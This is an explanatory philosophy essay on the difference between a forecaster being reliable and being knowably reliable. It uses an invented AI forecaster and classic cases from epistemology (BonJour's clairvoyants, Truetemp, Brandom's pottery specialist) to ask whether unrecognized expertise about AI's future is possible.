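# Being reliable and being knowably reliable about the future of AI

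## What is the difference between being reliable and being knowably reliable?

A forecaster is *reliable* if her way of forming forecasts tends to give true or accurate ones across the relevant range of cases. She is *knowably reliable* to a particular person if that person can also come to know this from the evidence available to them now. A forecaster can therefore be reliable even though nobody has the evidence to tell. This matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because forecasters disagree widely, on questions ranging from next year's scores on a standard test to the chance that AI causes human extinction, and anyone who has to plan around AI must decide whose forecasts to use. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, have argued since the 1970s about how much the difference matters, mostly using examples about eyesight and memory. It is also a practical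 problem for researchers who run forecasting tournaments, which are contests that score predictions against what happens.

Vera is an invented forecaster who has spent years around machine-learning research. She reads the papers and the companies' announcements and arrives at probabilities, such as 20% that one thing will happen by 2040 and 70% that another will, but she can say little about how she reaches them. All her forecasts concern outcomes many years away, so none can be scored yet. By stipulation, her method is very good, but neither she nor anyone else in the example can check this. Vera has *unrecognized expertise*, meaning reliability that neither its possessor nor anyone else is in a position to confirm. Someone is *in a position to know* something if they can know it from the evidence they have, without new investigation. Whether Vera counts as an expert depends on how one defines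 an expert.

### Right once, reliable, known to be reliable

A novice and an expert bird-watcher are in the woods when a pink-spotted flycatcher lands on a branch. Both immediately identify it correctly, but the expert has matched what he sees to what he remembers about the species, while the novice has jumped to the conclusion out of excitement. Only the expert's method would also work well on other birds. This example, from the philosopher Richard Feldman, appears in the 2015 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008).

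Reliability is a property of a way of judging rather than of a single judgment, which can only be right or wrong. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, defined reliability, as a first approximation, as the tendency of a process to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. He added that only a type of process can have a property such as producing truth 80% of the time. If a process is described so narrowly that it has only one instance ("guessing flycatcher, in this wood, this morning"), its success rate must be either 0% or 100%, which is not useful.

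A claim of reliability therefore needs a range of cases, and the choice of range can change the verdict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* gives the example of Henry, who drives through countryside full of barn façades and happens to point at the one real barn. He is generally good at recognizing barns by sight, but on that road he could easily have been wrong. Vera might be excellent at forecasting when laboratories reach technical milestones and hopeless at forecasting how parliaments respond, so we have to stipulate that she does well across the kinds of AI outcome she forecasts. The claim also needs a date, because reliability can change over time. Weather forecasts are more reliable now than they were twenty years ago, and a way of forecasting AI could also get better or worse.

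"Tendency" also has two readings, and Goldman deliberately left the choice open. It can refer to how often the process gives the truth in the actual long run, or to how often it would do so if events had gone somewhat differently. The two hardly differ for bird-watching, but they may for Vera, because AI has only one history and many of her questions get a single trial. Calling her reliable therefore has to mean, in large part, that she would also have done well if events had gone slightly differently.

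A forecaster can be reliable before anyone knows it, and finding out usually takes a long time. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, an essay by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, estimates that it requires a record of roughly 100 separate questions. The project, the tournament that first identified "superforecasters" (generalists selected for high accuracy on past short-range questions), needed nine months to establish records of that size. Five correct answers are too few to show that someone is reliable. A person who answers five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin gets all five right one time in 32, so among 1,000 coin-tossers, about 31 will have the same perfect record as an accurate forecaster who got all five right.

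Her method was just as good before the hundredth question as after it. Only her *track record* changed, meaning her past forecasts compared with outcomes that people now know. A reliable forecaster with a complete record is knowably reliable to anyone who has access to it, even if nobody has added up the results and so nobody yet knows that she is reliable. Vera has a record of her forecasts but no outcomes to compare them with.

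### What reliability means for probabilities

For flat yes-or-no claims, the measure of reliability is the share that turn out true. How high that share must be is vague, but philosophers usually want it well above one half and do not insist on perfection.

Vera usually gives probabilities rather than flat claims. Tang points out in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence* that a degree of confidence is not in general true or false. If Vera gives an event a 20% chance and it happens, she has not made a mistake, since such events do sometimes happen. The usual remedy is to look at many forecasts together and check their *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Bas van Fraassen explained it with a weather forecaster, who is perfectly calibrated over a year if, for every probability he announced, it rained on that proportion of the days on which he announced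 it. The idea goes back at least to Frank Ramsey, whom Dunn (2014) credits in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*.

Suppose that, long after the present story ends, 100 of Vera's questions have come due, with these results.

| Vera's forecast | Questions | Events that happened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 90% | 40 | 36 | 90% |

She is perfectly calibrated, but so is a man who knows nothing about AI and answers "50%" every time, because half of the 100 events happened. Goldman raised this kind of objection in 1986. The 2021 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains that someone whose opinions are true 70% of the time can be perfectly calibrated by holding each of them with 70% confidence, whether or not she has any good reason to.

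Vera scores better than the man who always answers 50% on the Brier score, a common measure of accuracy. The score for each forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so 0 is the best possible score and 1 is the worst. Over the 100 questions, Vera averages 0.122 and the man averages 0.25.

The Brier score has its own drawback, which Dunn and Tang both stress: a forecaster can score badly because her questions are hard. Some evidence warrants only middling confidence. In Tang's example, a dim silhouette might be a horse, and 60% may be exactly the right confidence. Yet a process that always outputs 60%, and is right to do so, averages a Brier score of 0.24, hardly better than someone who knows nothing.

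Dunn prefers calibration, but requires that confidence would also have matched frequency in nearby ways the world might have gone, which excludes people who are calibrated by accident. Tang replies that a calibrated process may still ignore relevant evidence, and would also require that the confidence rest on grounds that make the event about that probable. Vera's case doesn't depend on who is right, because we can stipulate that her probabilities match the frequencies, would have matched them in similar circumstances, and change with the evidence.

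### Who knows about it

A reliable television weather forecaster, for example, can know that she is reliable, and so can her viewers. After a year of rain forecasts, any of them can compare her forecasts with the rainfall records.

Sometimes onlookers know that a person is reliable when the person does not. In one of Goldman's examples, Geraldine shoots baskets at her local gym while her friend Henry watches her sink more than 80% of her shots. Henry can conclude that her technique is fairly reliable, even if he could not describe it in detail. If we add that Geraldine never counts her shots and remembers mainly her misses, then Henry knows that her technique is fairly reliable but she does not.

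A person can know *that* she is reliable without knowing *how* she does it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* gives the example of chicken-sexers, who reliably sort male chicks from female ones without knowing how, presumably by cues they never consciously notice. If the hatchery counts a sorter's errors and gives her the figure, she and her employer both know that she is good at it, though neither can explain why. So Vera's reliability can't be known because the outcomes are missing, not because she can't describe her method.

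A forecaster can also know that he is reliable when nobody else does. For ten years, a man with migraines has noted in a diary each time he felt one coming on, and nearly every time it came. He has good evidence that his warnings are reliable, but his colleagues have only his word, at least until he shows them the diary.

Suppose a commuter guesses what strangers on the train do for a living and is right four times out of five, far more often than chance would allow. She never asks them, so neither she nor anyone else knows that she is reliable. Vera is in the same position, except that the commuter could check her guesses by asking, and Vera can't check her predictions about 2040 until then.

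### How firmly a forecast resists confirmation

"Nobody can confirm it" may describe a delay of a few months or a permanent condition, and AI forecasts include both.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that some AI system will score above 90% on a particular benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, by the end of next year. To check the forecast, we only have to wait until the following January and look up the score. One result tells us little about the forecaster's reliability, but there are many benchmark questions, so a patient observer can build a track record from them. If Vera had worked on such questions, people would soon have recognized that she was reliable.

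A forecast of when human-level AI will arrive, meaning systems that match people at most intellectual work, is harder to check. Suppose Vera puts the chance at 50% by 2045, and a government must decide in 2028 whether to reorganize its schools in response. Evidence will come in, but nobody can confirm the forecast before the decision is due. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes how this affects forecasting tournaments. When correct answers may be decades away, organizers lose the accuracy scores they use to identify and reward skilled forecasters. How serious the problem is depends as much on the decision as on the forecast, because a government that could wait until 2050 would have an outcome to check the forecast against. But that would be only one outcome, and people might still disagree about what counts as human-level.

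It may never be possible to confirm that a forecast of human extinction was reliable. In January 2025 the forecasting site Metaculus showed a community estimate of 1%, from 1,285 forecasters, on the question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* Someone can score those forecasts in 2100 only if humans have survived, so every score will favour the lower number. If humans survive, a forecast of 1% gets a Brier score of 0.0001 and a forecast of 20% gets 0.04, where lower is better. But survival wouldn't show that the 20% forecast was wrong, because that forecast also held survival to be four times as likely as extinction.

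Metaculus has also asked specifically about AI, with a threshold just short of extinction: *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* A few thousand survivors could in principle check the answer. The 44 forecasters had a median of 1% and a mean of 19.1%, so some must have given far higher probabilities than the rest. There is no record of resolved extinctions to show which of them to believe.

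Forecasts about the effects of policies, like forecasts about extinction, are hard to score. Karger and colleagues note that questions about policy effects rarely resolve. If a government orders people to wear masks in a pandemic, nobody can observe how many would have died without the order. A forecast of how many accidents a law on AI would prevent can't be checked for the same reason, however long we wait.

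### The philosophical terms

*Externalism* is the view that facts a believer has no access to, such as the reliability of her method, can make her belief justified or make it knowledge. A philosopher can be an externalist about knowledge while holding that justification depends only on the believer's own perspective. An externalist about justification can also give that perspective a role, for example by holding that justification requires both good reasons and a reliable method.

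*Internalism* is the view that whatever justifies a belief must be accessible to the believer on reflection. Some internalists instead say that justification depends on the believer's mental life. Both groups hold that if a second forecaster had exactly the same inner life as Vera, including her memories, reasoning and feeling of confidence, the same beliefs would be justified for both women, even if the second forecaster's method were worthless. Externalists allow that their justification may differ.

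*Process reliabilism* is the externalist theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it and nothing defeats it. Goldman gave the theory its standard form. He requires reasoning to yield mostly true conclusions only when its premises are true, since it cannot be expected to yield truths from false ones, but the premises must themselves be justified. A forecast based on what companies announce about their own systems is therefore justified only if the forecaster is justified in believing those announcements. On Goldman's account, a person can also have a justified belief without knowing that it is justified. His example is someone who once had compelling evidence for a belief but has long forgotten that evidence and could not now defend the belief.

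A *defeater* is something that removes the justification a belief would otherwise have. Alice looks at a red vase in good light and believes that it is red. A friend then tells her that the vase is white and that red lamps are shining on it. The friend is mistaken, but after hearing this, Alice no longer seems justified in her belief, however reliable her eyesight is. For Vera, a defeater might be a convincing report that people who forecast AI the way she does do no better than chance. The report could remove her justification even if it were wrong about her.

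## Can someone be an expert on AI's future if nobody can tell?

Suppose Vera forecasts AI very well, but nobody can check that she does. Many philosophers would still call her an expert, because they define experts by how much they get right. Others start with what people want experts for, and Vera seems to be of little use to people who can't tell that her forecasts are good.

### Experts as people who have the truth

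Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, separates being an expert from having a reputation as one. He first defines experts in a subject as people who have more true beliefs about it, fewer false ones, or both, than the vast majority of people. He then adds that an expert must have a substantial number of true beliefs, so someone who merely avoids a few common mistakes does not qualify. An expert must also have the skill to find true answers to new questions in the subject.

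Requiring experts to have "fewer false ones" causes trouble, because a person who has never thought about AI has no false beliefs about it, which is fewer than Vera has. Croce, in *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, discusses an objection by Oliver Scholz and David Coady that specialists may well have more false beliefs than laypeople because they form many more beliefs. In a footnote in *Expertise*, Goldman (2016) suggests that experts might only need a comparatively high ratio of true beliefs to false ones. On the revised definition, the *truth-ratio account*, an expert has many more true beliefs in a domain than most people and a higher ratio of true beliefs to false ones.

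Vera's imagined results on 100 questions show how the repair works. If we count each 90% forecast as a belief that the event will happen and each 10% forecast as a belief that it won't, Vera has 80 beliefs, 72 true and 8 false. A cautious neighbour might commit himself on only 20 of the questions and get 15 right. Vera has more false beliefs than he does (8 against 5), but she also has more true ones (72 against 15), and she has nine true beliefs for every false one, compared with his three. This count ignores her 50% forecasts, so the Brier score is a better measure for someone who forecasts in probabilities, but the idea is the same.

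Some philosophers hold that claims about the future are neither true nor false until the time comes. If they are right, Vera doesn't yet have any true beliefs about 2040. But she already has the skill of answering new questions well, which is the part of Goldman's definition that matters most for a forecaster.

None of these conditions is about what anyone thinks of the expert. Goldman defines a *reputational expert* as someone widely believed to be an expert, whether or not he is one, so a reputation for expertise presupposes some idea of what expertise is. He also lists signs that might help a layperson choose between rival experts, such as track records, but these are evidence of expertise and not part of it. Vera therefore qualifies. Goldman later accepted this kind of consequence. He considered the objection that his view may leave us unable to tell whether someone was an expert until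 decades or centuries after her death, and replied that being hard to discover doesn't stop something from being a fact.

Watson, in *Expertise and Cognition*, explains the appeal of defining expertise by truth. Without some objective basis for expertise, any group would have an equal claim to decide who the experts are, and climate sceptics could claim the same authority as climate scientists. The difficulty, Watson adds, is that physicists now reject many of the beliefs of Copernicus, Kepler and Newton, who still seem to have been experts. A forecaster could have similar bad luck. She might reason as well as anyone could from the evidence of 2026, and then a war that destroys most of the world's chip factories could spoil dozens of her forecasts at once. Vera avoids this problem only because we have stipulated that her method is accurate.

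Goldman's requirement of a substantial number of truths also matters here, because perhaps nobody forecasts AI well over long periods. Coady would drop the requirement and count as an expert anyone who is significantly better informed than most people in her community. If everyone forecasts the AI of 2045 badly but one woman does noticeably better than the rest, she could be an expert by Coady's definition but not by Goldman's.

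Goldman also allows a weaker sense of "expert". He distinguishes the main questions in a subject from questions about the existing evidence and what prominent researchers make of it. A professor might know every published argument about when human-level AI will arrive, and who holds which view, but make poor forecasts himself. He would be an expert in the weak sense. Other people can confirm this today by questioning him about the papers, whereas they can't yet check Vera's forecasts. But this confirms only that he knows the debate, and a government that wants to know about 2045 needs someone who is right about the main question.

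### The pottery specialist

The philosopher Robert Brandom gives the example of an expert who does not trust her own ability. A specialist in Central American pottery has learned over the years to tell Toltec shards from Aztec ones by looking at them. She is reliable, though not infallible, and cannot point to any features that guide her. She just finds herself believing that one piece is Toltec and another Aztec. She won't risk her professional reputation on these impressions, so she examines the shards under a microscope and runs chemical tests before she reports anything.

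Her colleagues have followed her work for years and noticed that her first impressions are usually right. When the tests confirm one of them, they can reasonably say that she knew the shard was Toltec before she reached for the microscope. Brandom uses the case to show that a person can know something without being able to justify it, and even without believing that she is reliable. He regards this as the central insight of reliabilism.

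The specialist doubts herself, but her colleagues have compared many of her impressions with the laboratory results that followed, and they have good evidence that her impressions are reliable. Nobody has comparable evidence about Vera. The specialist's case shows that an expert need not recognize her own reliability, but it leaves open whether she could be an expert if nobody recognized it.

We could change the story so that the colleagues never notice. The specialist is just as accurate as before, and it is natural to say she still knows which shards are Toltec. But she would still be knowably reliable to her colleagues, because her notebooks contain the test results, even though none of them had looked there.

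To get a case like Vera's, we also have to remove the microscope and the chemicals. Then no one can tell the specialist from a colleague who has equally strong feelings about shards and is wrong half the time. The two women still differ, because the shards really are Toltec or Aztec and only the specialist sorts them correctly, so the idea of unrecognized reliability makes sense. It is less obvious that the specialist *knows* which shards are Toltec, since her colleagues' evidence may have been part of what made that plausible in the original story.

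### Brandom's two limits

Brandom thinks that people can have knowledge without reasons only as an exception. A parrot trained to squawk "red" whenever it sees something red may be very reliable. But it doesn't believe that anything is red, because it doesn't understand that red things are coloured, or that something red all over can't be green all over. On Brandom's view, a creature has beliefs only if it can treat some claims as reasons for or against others. A community whose members never gave reasons would therefore have no beliefs, and so no knowledge, however reliably they responded to the world. A pottery specialist can do without reasons for one kind of belief because she and the people around her give reasons for most of their others.

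Vera is well within this limit, because she can explain what a benchmark is and why she believes what a particular paper reports, even if she can't explain her 20% forecast. Brandom's argument wouldn't rule out a whole profession of forecasters like her, as long as they gave reasons in the rest of their lives. But nobody in such a profession would be in the position of the specialist's colleagues.

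His other limit concerns what people do when they call someone reliable. A colleague who calls the pottery specialist reliable commits himself to inferences like the one from "she takes this shard to be Toltec" to "this shard is Toltec". Brandom supports this with the barn façades. The facts about the barns don't determine which barns to count, so whoever judges Henry's reliability has to choose.

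So nobody can sensibly say, "Vera is a reliable forecaster of AI, but I have no idea whether to go by her forecasts." Anyone who calls her reliable is committed to taking her 20% seriously, and to adopting it if they have nothing else to go on. When we stipulate that Vera is reliable, we take the observer's position, which nobody in her world occupies. People in her world can say only something more general, such as "one of the thousand people who publish forecasts about AI is probably very good," which doesn't commit them to any particular person's forecasts. They can have grounds to think that unrecognized expertise exists somewhere, but they can't identify a case of it, because anyone with good grounds for naming Vera would have recognized her expertise.

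Vera could still be reliable before anybody notices. In 2060, someone who has the results could judge that Vera was already reliable in 2026, just as the specialist's colleagues judged that the specialist had known before doing the tests.

### What people want from experts

The case against calling Vera an expert starts from what people use experts for. In *Expertise*, Goldman himself proposes that an expert in a subject is someone who can help others, especially laypeople, solve problems or carry out tasks in it that they could not manage on their own, by passing on her knowledge or skill. He still denies that experts need a reputation, since an expert who has just arrived in town may be able to help even though nobody there knows of her.

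But a newcomer can usually prove herself. A plumber's first customer takes a small risk and sees whether the leak stops. However, if Vera tells a minister of education that there is a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2045, and the next visitor says 5%, the minister can't tell which of them is more reliable.

Whether Vera "can help" the minister depends on what counts as help. *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* counts it as help only if the expert actually passes on true beliefs or knowledge. If accurate opinions are enough, Vera can help anyone who happens to believe her. It is harder to see how she could give the minister knowledge. Goldman discusses the philosophers Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, who hold that a speaker's bare assertion gives a hearer some reason to accept it, even without evidence that the speaker is reliable. That might help Vera if she were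 the only person forecasting AI, but Goldman points out that this principle is useless when two speakers contradict each other, because the hearer can't accept what both of them say.

Edward Craig goes further and makes recognition an explicit requirement, although his subject is knowledge in general. *Epistemic Analysis and the Possibility of Good Informants* (MacBain, 2004) sets out his argument. People need true beliefs to act successfully, and they can't collect all of them alone. If one man is up a tree and can see whether a predator is coming, the people on the ground need to know whether to believe him. They need what Craig calls a *good informant*, someone who has the right answer and some detectable property that goes along with being right. Here that property is the man's position in the tree, and for a visitor looking for an address it might be that someone drives a taxi. Craig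 suggests that we have the concept of knowledge because we need to pick out such people. *Expertise: A Practical Explication* (Quast, 2016) applies Craig's method to expertise and concludes that the word refers to a kind of service.

Craig doesn't require every inquirer to be able to spot the informant herself, because people recommend informants to one another. A patient who can't judge surgeons, for example, can ask a nurse who can. Over time, these recommendations make the concept less tied to what one person needs at one moment. As MacBain explains, the informant then needs only a property that *someone* can detect.

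Vera fails even this weaker test, since nobody can detect that she is likely to be right. Michael Hannon, who has developed Craig's approach, weakens the test again, requiring only that someone could in principle recognize the informant. Vera might pass that test, because people in 2060 could compare her forecasts with what happened. But a minister who has to decide in 2028 can't use a property that nobody can detect until 2060, and the purpose of Craig's account was to explain how people find informants when they need them.

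Jonathan Dancy objected that Craig had confused what we look for with what we find. When we are ill, we want a doctor we can recognize, but being recognizable is not part of being a doctor. MacBain thinks Craig can reply that saying someone knows certifies her as a source for whoever may need one, so the idea of recognition is part of what "knows" means. MacBain adds that Craig never meant to give a strict definition, so a few odd cases don't refute him.

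Dancy seems to have the stronger argument. A doctor shipwrecked among strangers can set a broken leg whether or not they believe she is a doctor, and MacBain's answer explains only what people do when they vouch for her. The lack of a strict definition doesn't count against Vera either. If Craig's account allows for an unrecognized knower as an odd case, it gives no reason to say that she can't exist.

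### People who lack the mark

Catherine Elgin accepts that we need some way to pick out informants, but objects that Craig's requirement wrongs people who know things but lack the accepted mark. Craig mentions a confident manner as one such mark. Elgin points out that people learn how confident to be partly from how others treat them. A girl who has heard all her life that girls are bad at mathematics may answer a question correctly but hesitantly. People may also see the same manner as authoritative in a white man and pushy in a woman.

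Elgin's historical example is the Royal Society, which at first admitted only gentlemen, on the theory that a man of independent means had no reason to lie. As a result, it missed out on the knowledge of instrument makers, navigators and apothecaries, and its members were slow to check one another's results. She also discusses the film *Good Will Hunting*, in which a young janitor solves mathematical problems that the graduate students could not. Asking a professor is still usually the better policy, but Elgin thinks people who dismiss the janitor do him an injustice.

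The same thing could happen in AI forecasting. Journalists might consult people who work at famous laboratories and speak well on stage, but never consult a librarian whose forecasts are better than any of theirs.

Elgin wants to replace social marks with marks that concern how a person handles evidence: whether she is sincere, weighs evidence scrupulously, knows the limits of her competence, and has been a good source on similar questions before. Vera could show several of these qualities. An acquaintance might notice that she reads papers to the end and readily admits when she doesn't know something. This would be some reason to think she is honest and careful, but honest and careful people can still be badly wrong about AI in 2045.

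Another difference between Vera and the people in Elgin's examples is that there is no evidence of her accuracy yet. The janitor left his solutions on a blackboard, where any mathematician could check them, and members of the Royal Society could have tested a navigator's methods at sea. In both cases, people ignored evidence of ability because of who had produced it. Elgin makes an exception for innocent mistakes about how competent someone is, so a minister who gives Vera a fair hearing and then passes her over does her no injustice of this kind.

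Elgin's choice of words does help Vera a little. To keep the argument simple, Elgin lets Craig reserve the word "knowledge" for people who carry the mark, and she calls people who reliably believe the truth without carrying it "cognizant" of the facts. Even if Craig is right about the word "knowledge", these people still have an ability that we can describe.

### Which role does the word "expert" name?

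Croce argues that people who define experts by their function have had two functions in mind. On a *novice-oriented* account, an expert gives laypeople information or help they lack. On a *research-oriented* account, an expert can contribute to the progress of her subject by giving true answers to disputed questions.

He prefers the research-oriented account, and gives examples of people who have one ability without the other. Shyler is a chemist who makes and publishes discoveries, but avoids people as far as her job allows and is hopeless at explaining anything to a beginner. She is plainly an expert. Loren is a grandmother with a vague knowledge of zoology who is good at helping her grandson understand how fish breathe, but she is not an expert on fish.

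Shyler shows that an expert need not be useful to laypeople. But other chemists can read her papers and repeat her experiments, so she doesn't show that an expert can go unrecognized by everyone. Vera's forecasts are more like a chemical result that nobody can reproduce until 2045. She may be able to give the right answers to disputed questions, as Croce's definition requires. But if two other researchers disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, they can't yet settle it by learning that Vera gives it a 50% chance by 2045.

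Croce also thinks that experts need understanding, not just many true beliefs. He imagines a ski instructor, Denny, who memorizes the answers to 10,000 physiology questions so that his brother can cheat in an exam. Denny has far more true beliefs about physiology than most people, but he doesn't see how they fit together and couldn't answer a new question. Vera can answer new questions, but it's less clear whether she understands AI in Croce's sense, since she can say so little about how she arrives at her probabilities. After years of reading, she may have a good grasp of how the facts fit together but be bad at putting it into words. Or she may be more like the pottery specialist, who just sees that a shard is Toltec. Croce's account would classify her differently in the two cases because of how she thinks, not because of whether anyone has checked her results.

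These arguments don't show that being reliable requires being recognized as reliable. Even Craig's argument is about which people we have reason to call knowers, and the man in the tree would see the predator just as well if nobody on the ground could see him. Whether Vera's reliability counts as expertise depends on the role the speaker has in mind. A historian in 2060 who wants to know who in the 2020s understood where AI was going could rightly call Vera an expert. A minister who asks her staff in 2028 to find an expert wants someone she has good reason to consult, and her staff could find Vera only by luck.

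The same ambiguity affects the claim that there are no experts on the future of AI. It can mean that nobody forecasts AI accurately, or that nobody can show that they do. A lack of long-range track records is good evidence that nobody can show it, but it doesn't establish that nobody forecasts accurately.

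## Must a forecaster have reason to think herself reliable?

Someone looking back from 2060 could say that Vera's method was good all along, but Vera has to decide in 2026 whether to believe her forecasts, with no results to go by. Process reliabilism seems to count her as justified in believing them, because a reliable process produced them. Laurence BonJour gave the best-known argument against this view in *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980). He argued that being reliable does not justify a person's beliefs if she has no reason to think she is reliable.

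BonJour was concerned with an old puzzle about how beliefs are justified. Vera believes that AI systems will soon need less computing power because a paper reports it, and she believes the paper because its authors have been careful in the past. If every belief needs another justified belief behind it, the chain of reasons must go on forever, run in a circle or stop at something unsupported. Externalists reply that the chain can stop at a belief that has the right connection to the facts, even if the believer knows nothing about it. David Armstrong compared such a belief to the reading on a good thermometer: given the laws of nature, the person wouldn't have the belief unless it were true. BonJour objected that this exempts some beliefs from needing reasons without explaining why they should be exempt.

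### Four clairvoyants

To test the externalist's answer, BonJour imagined four people who have a reliable power of clairvoyance but no reason to think it reliable. They can sometimes tell what is happening far away without using their senses. He chose clairvoyance over eyesight because anyone who can see also has plenty of evidence that her eyes work. Each of the four comes to believe, correctly, that the President of the United States is in New York. Hauptli (2013) sets out the cases in order in *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour’s Structure of Empirical Knowledge*.

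Samantha believes that she is clairvoyant, although she has no reasons for or against thinking so. She believes that the President is in New York, despite good evidence from news reports, press releases and what look like live television pictures that he is in Washington.

Casper's evidence is about himself. He has tested his supposed power many times and has never confirmed it. This time the power is working perfectly, but he has no reason to think so.

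Maud's friends have given her a lot of evidence that nobody has such a power. She hasn't failed any tests herself, but her general knowledge of the world counts against trusting her belief.

BonJour thinks that none of the three is justified. Externalists can agree if they add that a reliable belief is justified only when the believer has no good reason to think that it is false or that beliefs of that kind are unreliable. The first requirement rules out Samantha's belief, and the second rules out Casper's and Maud's.

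These additions don't help with Norman, who has no evidence about whether clairvoyance is possible, whether he has it, or where the President is. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York. If only reasons against a reliable belief can make it unjustified, then Norman's belief is justified, because he has no such reasons.

BonJour thinks this is plainly the wrong result, and he considers two versions of the story. In the first, Norman believes that he is clairvoyant but has no reason to believe it. In the second, he doesn't believe that he is clairvoyant, so it is puzzling why he keeps believing something that he had, as far as he can tell, no way of finding out. BonJour says that in both versions Norman is irrational and irresponsible *from his own point of view*, and that his hidden reliability does not change this.

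BonJour then supposes that Norman also believes, on ordinary evidence, that the Attorney General is in Chicago, and must bet on one of his two beliefs. BonJour thinks it would be rational for Norman to bet on the belief about the Attorney General, even though his clairvoyance is completely reliable. An observer who knew about the clairvoyance could use Norman as a kind of thermometer, much as the pottery specialist's colleagues could use her first impressions, but Norman doesn't have the observer's information.

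### Truetemp, and what people say about him

Keith Lehrer's example of Mr. Truetemp (quoted in full in Nagel 2012, *Knowledge and Reliability*) replaces the psychic power with a machine. A surgeon secretly implants a tiny, accurate thermometer in Truetemp's head, along with a device that makes him think of the temperature the thermometer measures. Truetemp is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he accepts the thoughts without reflection and never checks them. He now thinks that it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer says that Truetemp surely does not know this.

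Other people are less sure. In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported giving students a similar story, in which a falling rock rewires a man's brain so that his estimates of the temperature are always right. They asked whether the man really knows the temperature or only believes it. Of 189 students with a Western background, 32% said he really knows, compared with 12% of 25 students with an East Asian background. The East Asian group was very small, and when Hamid Seyedsayamdost repeated the study he found no significant difference between such groups.

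Another experiment suggests that the answers depend on what people have just read. In 2008 Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Weinberg reported that they had students read several short stories in different orders and rate how far they agreed that the person in each one knew something. In a clear case of not knowing, a man has a special feeling that the next coin toss will come up heads, and it happens to do so. In a clear case of knowing, a woman learns about a dangerous gas from a scientific journal. The students were more willing to say that Truetemp knows the temperature after reading about the coin toss, and less willing after reading about the journal. Jennifer Wright found a similar effect in 2010, but also that answers to the clear cases were stable and that people were less confident about the cases on which their answers shifted.

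These results don't show that Lehrer is wrong, since most students in the first experiment agreed with him, but they make it risky to reject a theory of justification just because Truetemp seems not to know. BonJour would have to accept this, because he says that common-sense judgments about who knows what can be revised. His argument therefore depends mainly on his explanation of what is wrong with Norman.

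### Is clairvoyance a fair test?

Most readers of BonJour's cases believe clairvoyance doesn't exist. Zalabardo (2006), in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, argues that they may be unable to set this belief aside, even for the sake of the story. They may deny that Norman knows where the President is because they can't really imagine that his power works, or because they assume he must have come across the evidence against such powers.

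Wallis, in *Internalism and Irrationality*, makes the same complaint and retells the story without the clairvoyance. A person called Norm forms a belief through a perfectly reliable "process P" and has no other information for or against the belief. Wallis thinks it is now contentious to say either that Norm knows or that he doesn't. The retelling weakens the reaction against Norman, but it also leaves out what the process is like for the person who uses it, which is what BonJour thinks matters.

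Goldman agreed that Amanda, a clairvoyant from BonJour's later work, and Truetemp seem to lack knowledge, and he tried to explain why. He suggested that people judge a belief by comparing how it was formed with familiar good examples, such as seeing and remembering, and familiar bad ones, such as wishful thinking. Clairvoyance and implanted thermometers don't match any of the good examples, so people rate them poorly even when they are reliable. Nagel points out that this doesn't explain why many people feel that something is definitely wrong in these cases. If a case matches neither the good examples nor the bad ones, we might expect people to have no opinion about it.

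People can also lack reasons for beliefs they form through ordinary, reliable abilities. Robert Fogelin's example is sensing the position of one's own limbs. Most people can tell with their eyes closed that their legs are slightly apart, but have no idea how they can tell. If they think there are only five senses, their beliefs even imply that the sense they are using doesn't exist. Fogelin denies that this makes their beliefs about their legs irrational or irresponsible.

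An example in Srinivasan's *Radical Externalism* is closer to forecasting. Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, has dinner at a friend's house, where the friend's father is polite and generous. She leaves convinced that he is racist against Arabs, but when she thinks back over the evening, she can't identify what he did to convince her. Srinivasan presents the case as a new challenge for internalism. If Nour is good at noticing such things, many people will want to say she is right to trust her impression. Like Vera, Nour has taken in a lot of relevant information and can't say how it led her to her conclusion.

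### A justified belief and a responsible believer

BonJour assumes that if Norman is irresponsible in holding a belief, the belief can't be justified. Alvin Plantinga offers a counterexample. Suppose Plantinga becomes convinced that he has a duty never to believe that he is seeing something red. He walks around London and struggles to resist the belief each time he passes a postbox. When a large red bus appears, he gives up and believes his eyes. He has violated what he takes to be his duty, but it is hard to deny that he knows he is seeing something red.

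BonJour says that Norman is irresponsible from his own point of view. Zalabardo questions this and asks what it could mean. If the aim is to believe what is true, a person acts responsibly from her own point of view when she has done all she thinks she can to find out whether her belief is true. She has failed to do so only if there is a source of evidence that she thinks is available to her and might change her mind.

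In Zalabardo's example, Clara is lost in the market in Marrakech but feels certain which way her hotel is. If she has a map in her bag and doesn't look at it, we can blame her. If she has no map and there is nobody to ask, she has done her best, even though she has only her sense of direction to go on. Norman might be in the same position, since BonJour doesn't describe him as ignoring a source he could have used. If we add that his wife works in the White House travel office and that he hasn't bothered to ask her, he is irresponsible. But an externalist could add this kind of responsibility to the conditions for justification without requiring the believer to have evidence that she is reliable.

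This is a good answer to the charge that Norman is irresponsible, but it sets a low standard. Zalabardo accepts that even Samantha may be responsible by her own lights, if she has honestly weighed the news reports against her clairvoyance and found the clairvoyance more convincing. An honest person who is very bad at weighing evidence could meet this standard, so being responsible in Zalabardo's sense gives others little reason to think her belief is true.

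Nagel argues that the people in these stories are not reliable after all. She calls them "blindly accurate", because they are usually right but have no accessible evidence that they are. She relies on a distinction in psychology between fast, automatic thinking, such as recognizing a friend's face, and slow, deliberate thinking, such as long division. Automatic thinking can be reliable without any conscious reasons, but deliberate thinking works on what is consciously in mind and is reliable only if that material is adequate.

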